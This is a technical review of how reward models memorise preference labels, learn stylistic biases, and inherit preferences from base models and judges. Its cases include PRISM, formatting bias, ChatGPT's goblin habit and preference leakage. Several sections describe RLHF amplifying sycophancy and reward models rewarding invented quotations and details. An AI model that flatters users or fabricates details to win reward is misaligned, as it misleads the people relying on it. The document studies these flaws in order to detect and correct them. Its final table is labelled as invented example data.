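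A high value doesn't show why a label was hard to predict. The annotator in the second row may have an unusual taste for free verse or may have clicked the wrong button, and a reward model can memorise either. Memorisation also differs somewhat from leakage, because a reward model can memorise one label and apply it nowhere else, in which case other users will never notice. A taste that it applies to everybody's responses would show up in its predictions for held-out pairs.

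### The two datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes conversations that annotators held with language models on topics of their choice, often about values or controversial issues. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt. The annotator rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then supplied both responses in every later turn. PRISM yields about 57,900 response pairs from 1,400 annotators.

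The second dataset, Community Alignment (Community for short), comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). One model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote all the responses, and annotators picked the best of four without rating them. Verhoeven and colleagues used an English-language portion with 137,000 pairs from about 770 annotators in India and the United States.

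The researchers kept or removed all of an annotator's pairs together, so a reward model couldn't learn a person's taste from some pairs and apply it to that person's held-out pairs. But each annotator contributed about 40 pairs in PRISM and 180 in Community, so a high memorisation value for one pair could partly reflect what the model learned from the same person's other pairs. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because memorisation varied more within each annotator's pairs than between annotators.

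The researchers trained small reward models, with one billion parameters, for three passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one pass, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The researchers kept training past the best point to study memorisation, so they probably found more of it than a developer who stopped earlier would. A smaller version of the experiment on PRISM, with a three-billion-parameter model, gave very similar results and slightly more memorisation. Reward models with tens of billions of parameters might still behave differently.

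### What goes with memorisation

Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by properties such as the responses' length and politeness and the annotator's education. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from these properties, then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each property contributed. The table shows the average size of each property's contribution on a relative scale.

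| Property | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | PRISM, memorisation | Community, in training | Community, held out | Community, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the responses | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Which models wrote them | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
| Annotator's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
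| Compliance and related behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Together, the properties explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community. Their contributions are only correlations, because nobody changed a property to see whether memorisation changed with it.

### Wide gaps

In PRISM, the further apart an annotator rated two responses, the more confidently the reward models predicted the choice after training on it. On held-out pairs, the rating gap made little difference to their confidence except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorise easy pairs, where pushing the scores further apart is a safe way to lower the loss. They argue that an ideal reward model would instead memorise the subtle or controversial cases.

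But these pairs were easy for the annotators and apparently not for the reward models, since the models were mostly no better at predicting them in held-out data.

The training method also caused some of the pattern. For PRISM, the loss included the gap between the annotator's ratings, in a form taken from Meta's Llama 2. When the ratings are far apart, this term pushes the chosen response's score up to one point further ahead. Increasing the lead from two points to three raises the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred from 88% to 95%. The term directly affects only pairs in the training data.

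The loss for Community had no such term, yet the gap was an even stronger predictor there. The gap measured something different, though, because Community's annotators gave no ratings. The researchers instead estimated it from how often different people chose each response to the same prompt. Only about 2% of conversations began with a shared prompt. A wide gap in Community means that most annotators agreed, so memorising those pairs would not mean learning someone's idiosyncrasy. Holding out one annotator also left the same responses in the training data with other people's labels.

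### Who wrote the response

The best predictor of memorisation in PRISM was which language models had written the pair of responses, although the reward models were never given those models' names. On held-out pairs, the reward models did much worse when an annotator had preferred a response from a generally unpopular language model to one from a popular model. Training on the pair itself removed a good part of this error. The reward models seem to have learned to recognise the styles of language models that usually win, and memorised the pairs in which those models lost.

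Which language model wrote an answer is a reasonable cue to the answer's quality. The reward models ranked the 21 language models in nearly the same order as the annotators did, and a stronger model's answer is usually better. The cue fails when a weaker model writes the better answer, and it may not help with a model outside the 21.

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in five public reward models. It compared their scores with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from anonymous language models. The scores mostly followed the human rankings, but a few language models, such as Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, scored much higher than their rankings justified. These overrated models had all been through preference training, so they may have learned to produce what reward models favour. That could explain their high scores even if the reward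 models hadn't learned to recognise them.

### When the annotator joined

Community's organisers recruited annotators in two waves, in spring and autumn 2025. The second wave was meant to bring in more people with less formal education. It supplied 13% of the annotators in the portion that Verhoeven and colleagues used, including nearly everyone with at most a secondary education.

The reward models predicted these annotators' choices less accurately than other people's, somewhat less for training pairs and much less for held-out pairs. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this. They conclude that the reward models memorised the recruitment wave, which the models would have had to infer from the annotators' prompts and choices.

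A simpler explanation is that these choices were harder to predict. If the second wave's labels were noisier, or its preferences less common, held-out predictions would be less accurate and training would recover part of the loss, even if the reward models couldn't distinguish the two waves. Education and recruitment date overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate their effects from each other or from the effect of any change in how the annotators worked. The cause affected about a hundred people, so it isn't one person's taste, but it could be a preference common in a narrow group, which would count as an idiosyncrasy, or a side effect of how the organisers collected the data.

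### Length and compliance

Length and compliance affected the reward models' predictions more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. In PRISM, the models tended to predict that annotators would prefer longer responses and responses that did what the user asked. When an annotator preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models usually had to memorise the choice. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation because the models learned exceptions to a simple rule in training but still relied on the rule for new pairs.

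This finding is the closest of the three to leakage, because the rule affects responses the reward model has never seen. It's less clear whose preference the rule reflects. If most annotators prefer longer answers, that preference isn't an idiosyncrasy, even if the reward model applies it too widely.

The evidence on length also comes mainly from short texts. PRISM's designers told the language models to limit responses to 50 words, and the chosen response in the most heavily memorised pairs was often very brief, sometimes a single word. A reward model that has learned to prefer a paragraph to one word may not prefer two pages to one. In Community, the direction of the length effect was weak and inconsistent, and refusals were too rare to study. Pairs that differ in only one property, like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), test such preferences more directly.

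Sycophancy explained little of the reward models' performance in either dataset, but *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that fine-tuning language models on PRISM amplified sycophancy. These findings are compatible, because a trait that annotators reward consistently needn't cause many prediction errors.

### One model or many

A reward model can use authorship to predict a label only if the two responses come from different language models. Developers can therefore prevent this by sampling every response from one model.

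The logic is sound, but the contrast between PRISM and Community isn't strong evidence for it. Authorship couldn't predict anything in Community because it never varied. The datasets also differ in their annotators, prompts and response lengths. Comparisons within PRISM are confounded too. By a rough count, 70% of its pairs come from opening turns, where the two responses have different authors. Kirk and colleagues found that responses in later turns, which share an author, were more alike and got closer ratings. Pairs with different authors therefore tend to have wider rating gaps, and a regression can only partly separate the two effects.

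Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, deliberately varied the source of the responses, although they trained language models with DPO, without a separate reward model. When the chosen responses came from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the model in training, a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, and the training loss collapsed within a few steps. The resulting models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained only on pairs of their own responses. Controlling for length, formatting or relevance didn't remove the problem. In those mixed pairs, though, the model that wrote a response always matched its label, so authorship was a much stronger cue than it is in PRISM.

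Responses from a single model can still contain some cues of this kind. In each opening turn of Community, one of the four candidates was an ordinary Llama response, and the other three came from a prompt asking for responses that represent diverse values. In a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, Americans chose between an ordinary Llama response and three that the researchers had curated to express different values. They picked the ordinary one 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If Community's annotators had a similar preference, a reward model could predict many of their choices by recognising the ordinary response.

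Taking responses from a single source does not prevent models from learning the judge's taste either. Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-4o judge a value to favour, had it label three sets of candidate responses, and trained language models on the labels with DPO. The same judge then compared each trained model with its original. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

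| Value the judge favoured | One model, ordinary samples | PRISM's 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival (economic and physical security) | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Ordinary samples from one model mostly expressed similar values, so the trained model learned little about the judge's preference from the labels. When the responses differed in values, it learned the preference strongly. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want models to learn the preferences of different groups, but a developer trying to keep out one judge's values would see it as a risk.

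### Clean labels that a model still has to memorise

Pairs with wide rating gaps tend to have reliable labels, as the repeat-label studies suggested, yet the reward models in PRISM memorised these pairs the most. This can happen because a reliable label may still be hard to predict. Suppose an annotator rates one poem 95 and another 15 because the second gets a fact about the annotator's home town wrong. The annotator would almost certainly make the same choice again, so the label is reliable. But a small reward model with no information about the town might give that choice a probability of 55% when the pair is held out and 97% after training on it.

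The same would happen if the annotator disliked the second poem purely out of personal taste. Kirk and colleagues also warn that slider ratings are noisy and hard to compare between annotators, so a wide rating gap is only a rough measure of how sure the annotator is.

Labels are less reliable when the two responses in a pair are close in quality, so similar pairs will often have conflicting labels. This makes it harder for a reward model to become confident about any of these pairs.

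These results may not apply directly to best-against-worst pairs, because the gaps in PRISM come from annotators' own ratings and nobody chose the pairs for having wide gaps. A language-model judge that applies one taste to thousands of extreme pairs gives a reward model many examples of a general rule, so the reward model may not need to memorise those labels one by one. The PRISM results do fit a puzzling finding from Lin and colleagues' training experiments, where wide-gap data made reward models more confident but did not make them agree more often with held-out human labels.

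## How slight stylistic leanings become strong preferences

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models trained on PRISM tended to favour longer responses. But those responses also differed in other ways, so the models may have been favouring something other than length. A more direct test is to change one feature of a response, keep the rest as similar as possible, and check whether the score changes. Such tests often show that reward models favour a style more consistently than people do, and a small imbalance in the training pairs can be enough to cause this.

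### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies the test to five features: length, structure (mostly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Here, a vague answer is one that touches on many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them.

The researchers built counterfactual pairs with GPT-4o, which answered a question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The test compares the two rewritten versions because rewriting also changes small things such as word choice, and these side effects should appear in both. The method isn't perfect. For instance, it is hard to make an answer longer without adding content.

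Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs from Skywork, scored the same pairs. The results use two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model, or the human majority, prefers the exaggerated version.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

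Overall, models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and made a different choice from people in about 40%. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. If every pair contains one response with the feature and one without, these correlations mean that people chose the exaggerated version about 44% of the time and the reward model chose it about 68% of the time.

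The gap between reward models and people varied widely by feature, which the averages don't show. The reward models picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs, while people picked it in 34%. For jargon the figures were 48% and 21%, so the reward models didn't favour jargon overall but penalised it much less than people did. On structure, the reward models and people had the same skew. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was lower than people's, yet they disagreed with people on 41% of the pairs, because two judges can choose the sycophantic answer equally often but in different pairs.

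Some of this disagreement is probably chance. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The human judges averaged 86% for vagueness, but only 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length. The comparison is rough because the judges could also declare a tie, but a different three people might well have reached the opposite verdict on many of these pairs. Chance doesn't explain the gap in skew on length, though, because random votes would have pulled the human figure towards 50%, and it was 34%.

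### From a small imbalance to a consistent preference

The researchers also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. Structure and jargon were more common in the responses people chose than in those they rejected. The other three features, including length, correlated with people's choices about as much as in the counterfactual test, where people leaned against longer answers. The imbalance helps explain the reward models' tolerance of jargon, but it doesn't obviously explain their preference for longer answers.

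Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) show the link between training pairs and learned preferences more clearly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They counted formatting features in the dataset used to train FsfairX, a public reward model. They then collected 200 responses with each feature, removed the feature, and checked which version FsfairX scored higher.

| Feature | Chosen responses with it | Rejected responses with it | FsfairX prefers the version with it |
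|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone ("Certainly") | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

All six preferences are in the same direction as the imbalance in the training data, even where the imbalance is tiny. But six features are too few to establish a rule, and FsfairX may have learned some of these preferences elsewhere.

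FsfairX prefers bold text 95.5% of the time, even though bold text was less than one percentage point more common in the preferred responses in its training data (2.40%) than in the rejected ones (1.74%). A reward model learns about bold text almost entirely from pairs in which only one response uses it, and the bold response won at least 58% of these (2.40 out of 2.40 + 1.74). The true figure is higher if both responses used bold text in some pairs. If the responses differed in no other way, the Bradley-Terry model would turn a 58% win rate into a score gap of about 0.32.

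That gap is modest, but the two versions in a counterfactual pair are otherwise identical, so if bold text adds 0.32 to every score, the bold version wins every time. A reward model that had learned the lean in its labels exactly would therefore have a skew of 100%. People with the same lean would choose the bold version 58% of the time, and a majority of three such people would choose it 62% of the time.

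Skew can therefore make a weak preference look strong, because it measures only which version scores higher, not by how much. This can't explain the result for length, where people and reward models leaned in opposite directions, but it could account for much of the 95.5%.

Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM preferred the version with bold text in 98% of the pairs they tested. Xiao and colleagues used ArmoRM to score the responses for the 21 pairings they compared. The highest-scoring responses therefore probably contained more bold text than the lowest-scoring ones, and models trained on pairs of these extremes may have learned to use it.

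### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately created an imbalance. They started with UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and removed every example containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had bold text or a list and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version.

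| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The filtered dataset had at most about 72,000 pairs, so 0.7% is around 500 pairs or fewer. But these were the only pairs in which just one response had the feature, and every one of them favoured the feature. The two responses differed in nothing else, so the reward model could lower its loss on these pairs only by scoring the feature higher. In ordinary data, some pairs would favour the response without the feature, and these 500 would probably have less effect.

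The remaining pairs all had fairly wide gaps. They gave no protection because neither response in them used bold text or lists.

### How optimisation strengthens a preference

Training a language model against the reward can make a slightly favored style much more common. The ideal solution weights each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the penalty strength. If λ is 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.32 for bold text multiplies the odds of using it by about 25. A model that used bold text in 1% of its answers would then use it in 20%, if responses were otherwise equally good.

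Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. If a share p of the original model's responses to a prompt have some trait, training changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it) / overall average weight

A trait that the model never shows can't grow, because p is then zero. While the trait is rare, a given difference in weights also tends to produce only a small change.

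The difference in weights comes from the labels on mixed pairs, in which one response has the trait and the other doesn't. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the trait raises the average score exactly when its average log-odds of winning mixed pairs are positive. A trait can therefore be favored in most mixed pairs and still lower the average score. Suppose flattering answers have a 60% chance of winning each of nine mixed pairs and a 1% chance of winning a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.4 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so their average is negative and flattery lowers the average score.

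Shapira and colleagues tested this account on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

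Newer reward models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that when users suggested a wrong answer, each of the five reward models it tested favored responses that agreed with the user in more than 24% of cases, and the oldest did so in 63%.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophantic labels are most common when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. Someone who believes a myth is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. PRISM's annotators did both, and *PRISM-X* reports that fine-tuning on their data amplified sycophancy, which fits the conjecture but doesn't test it.

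Zhang and colleagues tested whether formatting biases carry over from reward models to the language models trained with them. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with DPO. They did this with four reward models, three of which had been trained on the biased pairs. All four language models used more bold text and lists than before, including the one whose reward model had not been trained on any biased pairs.

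The habit grew more when training continued in rounds, each using new responses from the latest model. In a second experiment, one round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as a single pass through 60,000, and later rounds added more. Reinforcement learning also produced more bias than the single pass. The formula suggests one reason. As a rare habit becomes more common, more of the sampled responses differ in it, so the reward can strengthen it more often.

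### Searching for biases nobody has listed

These tests only find biases that somebody thought to look for. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search and ran it on Skywork-V2-8B, which belongs to the same family as the model that ranked responses in the UltraFeedback experiment by Pukdee and colleagues.

The search starts with sampled responses and their scores. A language model looks for attributes that seem more common among the high scorers. Other language models then rewrite responses to add or remove each attribute, which gives counterfactual pairs. The search measures two things for each attribute:

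- bias strength = average of (score with the attribute − score without it)
- judge's win rate = how often a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute

An attribute counts as a bias if its strength is positive and the judge's win rate is below 50%. The search keeps the most promising attributes, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests those variations.

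Wang and colleagues ran the search on 20 topics. A final test of 17 candidate preferences on new prompts confirmed ten. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found by chance. One sampled response contained a typo, so the language model proposed typos, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model penalised typos and repeated words but rewarded extra spaces.

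More worryingly, the search found that when users asked about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers containing an invented quotation from an official. The researchers then tested invented details in general. These raised the score by 2.52 on average, which in a Bradley-Terry model means a predicted 93% chance of being preferred, although the judge preferred such answers only 16% of the time. The average difference shows that this preference is strong, which skew alone could not show.

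The strength of a bias also depended on the topic. Lists made almost no difference across a broad mix of prompts (+0.02), but raised scores by 2.30 when users asked for how-to guides. Part of that increase may reflect a reasonable preference, since lists suit instructions.

Because the definition relies on a judge, the search can't find biases that the judge shares. It may also count sensible behaviour as a bias. One of the ten confirmed biases was suggesting that conspiracy believers see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them. Claude tended to mark this down, but many people would probably approve of it.

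The search also has trouble with rare habits. In a test with planted biases, the language model often proposed the right attribute even when its effect was small compared with random variation in the scores. It did much worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled responses had the attribute. With luck, later rounds can sometimes reach attributes absent from the samples, as with the triple spaces.

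In related work, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. It tests each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. For the reward model FsfairX, GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks 36% of the time, and those from the best trained explainer passed 48% of the time. A plausible explanation is therefore still more likely than not to fail at least one check.

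### The goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company had used in training. After GPT-5.1 launched in November, an investigation into verbal tics found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

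OpenAI then looked at which responses mentioned goblins. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", which was instructed to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine responses the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks, such as questions about fantasy games, are more likely to elicit these words and might also receive higher scores for unrelated reasons. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses containing either word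 in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

These weren't counterfactual pairs, because responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. The playfulness might have earned the higher scores, with goblins simply appearing more often in playful responses, much as the word "AI" appeared more often in better answers in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would help to separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the difference in scores.

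OpenAI also doesn't explain how it built the reward. It might have been a reward model trained on preference pairs, or a language model instructed to grade nerdiness. Scoring methods that use no preference pairs can favour a style too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that scored responses against written checklists. Things a response should include made up 90% of the weight, and responses grew longer during training. The goblin case therefore shows that an unintended preference in the reward reached the finished model, but it doesn't show that the choice of pairs caused that preference.

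The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only there. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Responses without the instructions started from a much lower level, so their absolute increase was smaller.

OpenAI describes a possible feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful responses mention goblins, so the model starts to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of its responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them, and this makes the habit stronger. The company found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It warns that reusing such responses in preference data could spread a tic in the same way.

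An outside experiment suggests that this reuse may have mattered a lot. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under one set of instructions and tested them under others. When the training instructions were simply "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other instructions. One model mentioned goblins in 60% of responses under the training instructions and 51% under others. When the training instructions described a playful mentor, which sounds close to Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to those instructions, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under others.

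When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins without special instructions, then trained it on goblins under more distinctive instructions, the average difference was only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier training. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI if reused responses had taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation before it received more Nerdy training. But the experiment taught the habit with examples rather than rewards, and much larger models might behave differently.

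OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

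## Preferences that come from the base model or a related judge

Developers build a reward model from a language model, called the base model, that has already learned from a vast amount of text, so the reward model can have preferences before it is trained on any labels. If a reward model was responsible for ChatGPT's goblins, for example, its preference for them could have come from the labels or from the base model.

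### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading public reward models. Four had Google's Gemma 2 as their base model and six had a version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers had each reward model score single words as answers to 54 variations on two questions, which asked for the best thing ever and the worst thing ever in one word. The words came from a psychological dictionary with two categories. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "friends").

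When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The models therefore seem to treat the words as answers to the question, because a model that scored "love" highly whatever the question would not show this reversal.

The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers in the whole vocabulary, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin, averaging 3.7 and 2.3.

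These ten models also differ in their training data and size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion. So the comparison alone can't show that the base model caused the difference.

### Reading the difference between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the base models' probabilities. Llama 3.2 3B favoured agency words and Gemma 2 2B favoured communion words, both before and after instruction tuning.

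The formula for the ideal result of RLHF, which weights each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), offers a way to express this difference as a reward. Solving it for the reward r, with λ again the penalty strength, gives

r = λ × (log new probability − log original probability) + a constant

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula also works if nobody trained the second model from the first. With Gemma as the original model and Llama as the new one, it gives an implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

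If Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 20%, the difference in log-probability is about 1.4. But the difference would be 6.9 for a nonsense word with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities, which gives about 0.17 for "Freedom" and almost nothing for the nonsense word. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered all ten.

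They then applied it to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the question about the greatest thing ever. Of the 85,517 vocabulary items the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest implicit reward and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

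This doesn't explain how the preference gets into a reward model, because a standard reward model doesn't use its base model's output probabilities. But it keeps the base model's internal representation of text, which probably affects how it generalises from the labels. If few training pairs contrast love with freedom, the labels don't determine which one the reward model scores higher, and the base model may.

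### How much more data helps

To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings. They tested the reward models with the question about the greatest thing ever.

In a run with about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores rose for communion words such as "families". About a third of the way through training, the gap stopped narrowing before it closed.

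The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the pairs made little difference, but closing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many pairs weren't enough for a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap didn't narrow at all in the Skywork run.

Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still had very different preferences after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its preferences.

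The figure of 100,000 is therefore only a rough guide. It comes from small models, one question and one reward model per combination of base model and dataset. The researchers also used LoRA, a method that freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights, so full training might remove more of the inherited preference. The total number of pairs may also matter less than how many of them contrast the two values. A developer who deliberately included such pairs might need far fewer pairs overall, but the researchers didn't test this.

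### Reward models and familiar responses

Base models also affect whose writing a reward model prefers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models with different base models rank them. A reward model might rank Qwen's responses highly because they are good, so the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Those built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses slightly higher than the others did, and the same was true for Llama and for Tulu, a family of open models descended from Llama.

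The lean remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. But reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's responses more than those trained on Skywork's data did, which makes sense because the Tulu data included responses written by a Tulu model.

*One Bias After Another* suggests that training data is one source of such preferences. It measured how typical each response was of a particular language model, compared with other language models, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. One of the reward models was built on DeBERTa, an older model unrelated to the Llama, Qwen and Gemma language models used in the comparison. Its correlations were about as large as the others', so a shared base model can't be the whole explanation.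 Some of the correlation may reflect quality, since text typical of a better model is often better.

### Judges that favour their students

A finished model can also appear to have learned a judge's preferences because the judge evaluating it is connected to its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that overrate models trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. Despite the name, this bias occurs in evaluation and inflates the trained model's result, whereas leakage into a reward model happens during training and changes the scores it gives to any response.

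The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller model, the students, to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another.

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's 55.1% of the time, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student only 36.8% of the time. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own judge exceeds its average win rate under both judges, averaged over the two students. Here it is 18.4%. When the students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 18.3 points here.

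Li and colleagues distinguished three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or by learning from its outputs, or both can belong to the same family. The table gives average scores on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard for Mistral-7B students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

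| Relation between judge and data generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, generator reuses the prompts it learned from | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, generator answers new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The bias isn't universal. The score for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. The score depends on the difference between the two judges, so it can't show which one is biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight of 20 judges favoured their own outputs, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias.

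The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so recognition doesn't explain the bias. Style seems to explain part of it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But rewriting may also have made the students' answers more alike in general, which would lower the score whatever caused the bias.

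In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini labelled pairs of responses, and the students learned from these labels through DPO instead of imitating the judges' text. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. This suggests that students pick up less of a judge's taste from its labels than from its writing, at least when the pairs aren't selected to differ in what the judge likes. The experiment trained only language models, not a separate reward model.

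### Swapping the judge and the base model

To find out whether a preference comes from the labels, a developer can change the judge while keeping the base model, prompts, response pairs and training settings the same. The developer then keeps the labels and changes the base model. The table gives invented results for a test of rhyme in goldfish poems, showing how often each reward model scores the rhyming version of a poem higher.

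| | Rhyme-loving judge | Neutral judge |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 80% | 65% |
| Base model B | 70% | 55% |

Changing the judge moves the result by 15 points, and changing the base model moves it by 10. A developer who trained only the first reward model would see 80% and might attribute all of it to the judge.

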